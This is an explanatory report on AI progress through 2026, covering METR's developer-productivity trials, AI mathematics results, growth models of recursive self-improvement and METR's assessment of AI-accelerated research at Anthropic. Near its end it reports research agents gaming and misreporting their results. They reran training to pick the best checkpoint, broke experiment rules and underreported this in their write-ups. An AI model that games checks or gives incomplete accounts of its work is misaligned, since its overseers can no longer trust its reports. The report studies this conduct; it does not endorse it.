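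When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, users could already choose from several reasoning models, and o3 was only four months old. At the ECI's rate of about 15.5 points a year, the record would rise roughly five points in four months. It had risen 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Frequent releases had made each step smaller and progress feel slower, as Lambert argued in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*.

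Impressions are still useful evidence when they come from people testing a model on their own work. Wildeford cited the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had not noticed an improvement in GPT-5's mathematics. Such reports can reveal gaps in a benchmark, but a few comparisons with the previous model are weak evidence about progress over several years.

### Was AI making workers more productive?

The best evidence for the sceptics came from a randomized trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

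Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

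Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which AI can inflate by writing longer programs or splitting a job into smaller parts. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Measured task time instead rose by 19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted larger savings than the developers did, of 39% and 38% respectively.

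The confidence interval, +2% to +39%, barely excludes no effect but easily excludes the time saving that everyone expected. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five had contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help these same developers. The trial covered a single period, so it couldn't show whether AI's usefulness was growing or stagnating.

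METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
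| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers now seemed to be faster with AI, but both new confidence intervals include zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

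These choices removed the tasks and developers that AI probably helped most, so METR thought the true time savings were likely larger. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. Time had also become harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

In February, METR called the new data very weak evidence for the size of any increase, but its later *Progress Report* (2026) says they suggest a "material acceleration". Participants' accounts support the view that AI had become more helpful, but don't show by how much.

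Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they depend on people judging their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The developers in the first trial had thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when they were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, the multiplier for March 2026 would be closer to 1.3 than 2. This is only a rough check, because the trial measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

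Spending is a less direct sign of usefulness. Wiblin noted that forecasters had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached about $30 billion. Businesses may buy tools that don't make their workers faster, but this much revenue is hard to explain if most customers found the products useless.

### Was general progress slowing?

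METR's time horizons offer the best evidence for a slowdown. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, they grew at close to the older rate of one doubling every seven months. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That is an 18% increase in about three and a half months, whereas even the seven-month trend would predict about 40%.

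However, the interval for the new model ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours, so METR couldn't rule out either the seven-month trend or the newer four-month one. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, was well above the slower trend. Any slowdown was from a very fast rate to one that still more than tripled horizons each year, and it ended within months.

The ECI showed no slowdown during 2025, and GPT-5 was in the middle of the index's faster trend. The argument that progress would slow in 2026 also lost much of its support. In July, Wiblin largely withdrew the claim about thinking time, citing a Redwood Research analysis of METR's results. The analysis found that models were producing much longer reasoning mainly because they were attempting longer tasks, which would also have taken people more time. A successful AI attempt still cost about 3% as much as paying a person. Wiblin cautioned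 that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but it removed the main reason to expect growth in task length to become unaffordable soon.

### What would a stall have meant for the labs?

No lab's published safety plan depended on whether progress was slowing in 2025. Google DeepMind's plan came closest to addressing the question. Shah and colleagues expected that a stall would make AI less dangerous and their research less valuable, so wrongly assuming a stall would have been a worse mistake for them than preparing too early.

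The other labs' leaders didn't publicly adopt the pessimists' dates. OpenAI announced its goals for automating AI research in October 2025, when pessimism about AI agents was widespread, and Amodei still thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be close.

In its assessment of near-term risk, METR judged that OpenAI models developed over the following six months were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive independently of human control. It based this partly on a deliberately aggressive projection that OpenAI's best model would have a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. The model came from a different company and was measured on a different set of tasks, so the estimate doesn't show that METR's projection for OpenAI was wrong. METR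 had also considered horizons below 20 hours too short for the dangers it was assessing. Still, the estimate was uncomfortably close to that limit, only months after growth had seemed to be slowing.

### Who changed their minds, and what doubts remain?

In October 2025, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take a decade. By December, he described new coding agents as a powerful alien tool that was transforming programming. Wiblin, who recounted this reversal, attributed it mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. The model's chance of making a mistake at each step had fallen far enough that people could delegate long, well-specified tasks to it, although it had not solved continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills through experience. By July 2026, Wiblin expected AGI about a year sooner than he had in January.

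Dwarkesh Patel took longer to change position. On 2 December 2025, he was "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). He argued that labs were paying to train models on specific skills, such as using Excel, which would make little sense if AI were about to learn new jobs as people do. Early in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

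On 13 November, Patel (2026) announced a very different view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The article cited evidence that labs were already using AI to speed up their own research, but Patel was especially influenced by mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

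The argument was that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is best at. A lab mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, whereas a mathematician usually wants to understand why something is true. The lab can test a method automatically, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Persistent agents could try many combinations of existing ideas and keep those that improved the score.

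In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) kept much of the earlier criticism, saying that AI remains worse than people at almost everything and that its poor ability to learn on the job still limits its usefulness. But Patel now argued that AI might be able to automate AI research without that ability, and that the automated researchers could then develop it. Cindy Wu replied that choosing a good measure that models can't exploit is much of the difficulty in building AGI. Patel answered that several hard-to-fake measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

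Several parts of the sceptical case therefore held up, but not the claim that general progress had slowed in 2025. Wiblin still didn't know how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy ones, or whether automated researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments. The industry also can't keep expanding by taking chips and electricity from other uses, because it will already be using a large share of both by about 2030. Computation may grow more slowly after that.

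Others disagreed about how far to revise their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that people were right to shorten their forecasts that autumn but should have done so months earlier, and that some were now overreacting. The researcher Ege Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

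## Where has AI passed human experts, and where has it not?

Patel changed his forecast largely because AI had begun to produce mathematics that no person had done before. In Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025, Shah and colleagues had already assumed that AI capabilities would keep rising after they reached the level of the most capable people. If so, labs will eventually have to oversee systems whose work their staff can't evaluate unaided, so the plan relied partly on AI systems that help people judge other systems' output.

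Anthropic's definition of powerful AI also requires a system to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, so an AI that surpassed every living mathematician could still fall far short of it.

### Tests that stopped being hard

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, solving the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI system. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

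METR was also running short of hard software tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to find the model's limits. Progress was slower when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, according to Newsroom America.

| Work | Earlier level | Level in 2026 |
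|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September) |
| METR's hardest software tasks | Some unsolved by any public model METR had tested | Claude Mythos 5 solved some of those (June) |
| Designing AI evaluations for METR | "Clearly below the bar" (a year earlier) | "Borderline above the bar" (November) |

Open problems are a better test of whether AI has passed the best people than benchmarks, where even high scores can't settle the question. FrontierMath uses problems with known answers, so a perfect score shows only that a model can find what someone already knew.

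### Mathematics that no human had done

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

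On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for frontier mathematics.

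OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of these solutions from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). However, the company published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't tell how much human guidance the other prompts contained.

The work was also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was around $1,100 to $11,000.

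One of the October results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. If none has a real part above θ, then the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by roughly

x^θ

at most. Mathematicians had never been able to rule out zeros in a whole vertical band of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled out any with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, puts them all at exactly 1/2. For primes below 10¹⁶, the October result limits the error to roughly 10¹⁴, and the Riemann hypothesis to roughly 10⁸.

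On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. A person contributed much more this time, so the result shows what an expert and a model can do together rather than what Claude can do alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier case and steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

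The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, but nobody has yet produced a version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody has followed the whole argument, but mathematicians know it is correct because they have a computer checker, which few other fields have.

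AI may not have been far ahead of people on this problem. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared work on a rival proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and had written a 900-page draft without AI. If that draft is correct, a person solved the problem at around the same time. The speed still surprised forecasters. Williams reported that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

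### Was it only a few lucky problems?

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and an annual rate 16 times that of the best earlier year, when four were solved. Some solutions came from AI systems and others from people with heavy AI assistance.

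Counterexamples, which can require more persistence than insight, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release had a similar share, with 78 out of 372. These figures are evidence against another suspicion, that AI mainly searches for counterexamples.

The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. The October paper on the zeta function described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, but still called the solutions "deeply creative". Good mathematicians do much of their work by combining known ideas in unexpected ways, so this is no reason to rank the results below human work. Whether AI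 can also invent entirely new theories is less clear, partly because mathematicians have only begun to study the longest proofs.

### A broken signature scheme

In cryptography, AI has also found a weakness that human experts had missed. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which show that a message is genuine, and was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

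Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs to break it. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

These results support Google DeepMind's assumption in mathematics and, more narrowly, in cryptography. Progress didn't level off when models reached the standard of strong human contestants, or when they had answered nearly every question that experts could set. The assumption can't yet be tested in fields where AI is still behind people. It would count against the assumption if models reached expert level in a field and then stopped improving, even as labs kept adding computation and research effort.

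### Where judgement still falls short

METR's 20 November update included tasks that could not be scored automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reported.

These results concern skills that matter for AI research. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, anticipating how a model might cheat and recognizing when a score would mislead. Judging an argument requires noticing a hidden assumption even when every sentence sounds plausible. An AI system would need both skills before a lab could trust it to plan safety research.

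METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement over an earlier Claude model, but limited that judgement to "verifiable tasks".

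Judgement is improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a year after models had been clearly below it. This is consistent with METR's staff finding none of the designs useful, since a design can be close to an acceptable standard without being one they would use. But the rating has only a few broad levels, so it can't show whether models will become reliable in one year or five. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

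If the philosophy test treats people's ratings as the right answers, a model that judged better than the raters would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Such a test can't reliably show that models have become better than people, though it can show that they are worse. The assumption that AI progress won't stop at human level may therefore be hardest to test in the fields where labs most need good judgement.

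OpenAI reported a similar gap in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November. Its models did less well on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which were easier to do and to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

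OpenAI's agents also failed at some short tasks. Naam's ratios imply that the longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability took people only about 12 minutes. Yet the agents completed nearly half of the tasks that took people two to four hours, so length alone doesn't explain their failures. Employees may ask for something impossible or leave out information that a colleague would know, which would lower the success rate at every length. Naam's critics raised impossible tasks as an objection.

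Results in other expert work are similarly mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 listed gains in coding, computer use, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. It also described weaknesses in chemistry and biology that limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

### Why checkable work improves first

Epoch AI pointed out that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a program can easily check the answers. It may take months to tell whether a new research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree.

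A simple model shows the cost of an unreliable judge. Suppose one way of working succeeds more often than another by a margin Δ, and a judge marks each attempt wrongly with probability ε. The difference in their average marks is then

(1 − 2ε) × Δ

and the number of attempts needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A judge who is wrong 40% of the time shrinks the difference to a fifth, so a lab needs about 25 times as many attempts. If each verdict also takes six months, the lab gets only two rounds of feedback a year.

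Those errors are random, so more data can average them out, but consistent errors are worse. If a judge always scores confident writing higher, reinforcement learning will produce confident writing, whether or not the ideas improve.

A reliable checker also helps after training, because it can discard failed attempts automatically. A model with a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and Lean can identify the proof that works. OpenAI failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried for the October release, yet the successes astonished mathematicians. A 10% success rate would be much less useful in designing evaluations, because METR's staff would have to read about ten proposals to find one good one.

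Checkability only partly explains where AI has passed human experts. A lab can test inference code for speed and correct output, yet OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of the company's complex inference tasks. Large systems contain many undocumented decisions, and a change can pass its own tests but break something elsewhere. Writing a program to check such a change correctly may be as hard as making the change.

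Researchers disagree about how far skill on checkable problems will carry over to other tasks. Williams raised the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The improvement in evaluation design suggests at least some skills carry over, though labs may also have trained their models on more judgement tasks.

### What unevenness does to a single date

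A forecast such as "powerful AI by early 2027" compresses many arrival dates into one. Let F(t) be the share of disciplines in which AI has matched the best people by time t. The date on which that share reaches some level q is

T(q) = the earliest t at which F(t) ≥ q

Anthropic's phrase "most disciplines" suggests setting q, the share of disciplines in which AI must pass the best people, just over 50%. Someone who cares about replacing nearly all experts might choose 90%. If AI passed the best people in another 10% of disciplines each year, it would reach these two thresholds about four years apart. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in every discipline could therefore appear to disagree about timelines because they chose different values of q.

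OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher avoids the question of how many disciplines count, but research itself requires many skills. A system that works alone needs every essential one, so the date it arrives depends on the skill AI masters last. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. If judgement remains the bottleneck, AI could write better code than any human researcher long before it can do the whole job.

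Dangerous abilities can also arrive before the general milestone of powerful AI. Two months after Anthropic announced the attack on HAWK, it considered the newer Opus 5.5 "far from substituting" for its own researchers. A lab that waited for powerful AI before preparing for expert-level codebreaking would have prepared too late. Labs can avoid this problem by setting a capability threshold for each dangerous skill and testing for each skill separately.

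## Is AI already speeding up AI development?

Among the skills that labs test for, AI research is special because a gain in it could speed up gains in all the others. In Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues treated this possibility as a background assumption, which they called "acceleration". They found it plausible that AI systems would automate research and development, leading to more numerous and more efficient AI systems that would automate still more research in a "runaway positive feedback loop". They gave no date for it.

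Shah and colleagues worried mainly that if AI began speeding up its own development, people at a lab might have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and respond to it. AI would then have to take on more of the safety work as well. They thought a lab could adapt their plan to build an AI safety researcher, though that was not its primary aim.

Researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), though they use the term in more than one way. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about an experiment with research agents, defines it as the automation of AI research using AI agents. A lab could meet that definition without a runaway loop, for example if full automation tripled the pace of progress and the pace then held steady. AI can also speed up research long before it automates all of it. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports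 for overlooking that possibility.

### When does the loop run away?

Shah and colleagues drew on models of economic growth. In the version they used, AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research they can do with a given amount of computation, and let c be the computation available, which stays fixed. Total research effort is then c × A, and efficiency grows as

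dA/dt = θ·(c·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = θ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings discoveries twice as fast, while lower values mean that researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

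g = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising as A rises. If λ is smaller, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and growth slows. The condition for a runaway loop is therefore r = λ/β > 1.

If β is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). Shah and colleagues cited an estimate of 0.83 for r, with a standard error of 0.15, based on the history of computer chess programs.

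| r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess estimate) | Falls by about 11% | 31% of the starting rate |
| 1 | None | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | Rises by about 15% | 4 times the starting rate |

At r = 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and if the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into less than four years. Physical limits would stop this well before then. The chess estimate suggests a slowdown, but it is only about 1.1 standard errors below 1. If its error is normally distributed, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1. Chess programs may also be a poor guide to language models.

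Automation could still be harmful if r is below 1, because a lab could face a drastic acceleration before progress slowed down again. Suppose a lab replaces its human researchers with AI systems that supply ten times as much effort. At λ = 0.83, progress immediately becomes 6.8 times as fast (10^0.83). It then slows by 11% with each doubling of efficiency, so it takes about 16 doublings to return to the old pace. By then, the AI systems would be some 75,000 times as efficient.

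The model's biggest omission is the computation needed for experiments. A researcher with a new training method has to train models to see if it works, and thinking faster doesn't provide more chips. If research effort and experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each, and the computation for experiments stays fixed, then r is halved. A value of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24% instead of raising it by 15%. But more efficient methods also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the true reduction in r is probably smaller.

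The model also assumes full automation from the start and leaves out how long training runs take. But holding computation fixed makes it conservative, since a lab with better AI could earn more money and buy more chips.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about acceleration inside a lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time researchers spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and conducted about 15 interviews with employees. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

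Anthropic gave METR far more information than outsiders usually see. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, unreleased models' benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

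The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that over about a year from October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier pace was itself a speedup that began in 2024 with reasoning models.

From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

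METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took these estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure matches 2^0.8, which attributes 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. The update put acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario by several of the same forecasters.

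Few outsiders had expected such a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 times in late September.

### Redactions and other readings

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redacted evidence did not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and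 researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

The published figure also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reported two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which could make Anthropic's scores the better guide.

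In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum contributor dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a different explanation fitted the data quite well, in which Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced the larger Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data rule out a jump alone, by dprkay's reading, but a jump with a moderate acceleration would leave less for AI assistance to explain. This resembles the explanation Todd favoured in the spring, an unusually large increase in training computation.

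Public models show less change. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models for METR's 20 November update, in which time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months in January, and progress 1.9 times as fast would have cut that to about 2.3 months. The two estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the November estimate fits the 1.4 figure for all developers better than the 1.9 figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI's public index also stayed on its existing trend through September.

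Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. The data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, but the scores of later internal models are not. An acceleration inside one lab could take months to appear in public indexes, and will be hard to see there if other labs are not speeding up as much.

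Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

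The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy gives a factor of two a formal role. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

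### How much would AI have to help?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

First, researchers provide only part of the progress. Effective compute also grows with the computation used in training, so if that keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra put the necessary speed-up at about 2.5 to 3 times. Earlier estimates of fourfold annual growth in computation and sixfold annual gains from better methods yield a similar answer:

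(2 × (ln 4 + ln 6) − ln 4) / ln 6 ≈ 2.8

Second, finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumed the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. If the computation for experiments hasn't sped up, making progress 2.8 times faster requires researchers' labour to rise by the square of 2.8, or nearly eightfold. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra gave a range of about four to nine times.

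Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra thought that after several months the help needed might be around tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. A tenfold gain would be as if every researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast, and Anthropic probably could not have matched that no matter how many people it hired.

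Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from its internal models, which Cotra found surprisingly close. That agreement is weak support, because METR's 2025 trial found that software developers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR had also objected to Anthropic's earlier survey, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

The result is very sensitive to the starting estimate. Cotra's first two steps can be repeated for the whole of METR's range, on the assumption that AI caused all the acceleration:

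| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in better methods | Gain in research labour | Share of working time AI must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 57% |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 7.7 times | 87% |
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 21 times | 95% |

The last column is the share of the original work that AI would have to take over from researchers for the same amount to get done. At the bottom of METR's range, AI could do this by writing and debugging code. At the central estimate, it would have to save seven-eighths of a researcher's time, which would be difficult if people still had to do all the planning and judging.

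### Agents working alone

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself, and in both it failed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working as agents, to invent a new way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and asked it to beat a strong existing method. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI cut off their internet access.

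On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods it could see. In the longer report of the same name, Owen (2026) put Fable 5's gain at 2%, effectively no improvement.

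Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the one that scored highest. If scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was rerunning training "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. People would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

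Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without crediting it, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye took this as a sign that AI still has difficulty carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no single score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions,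 then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when they didn't work, and settled for dull negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

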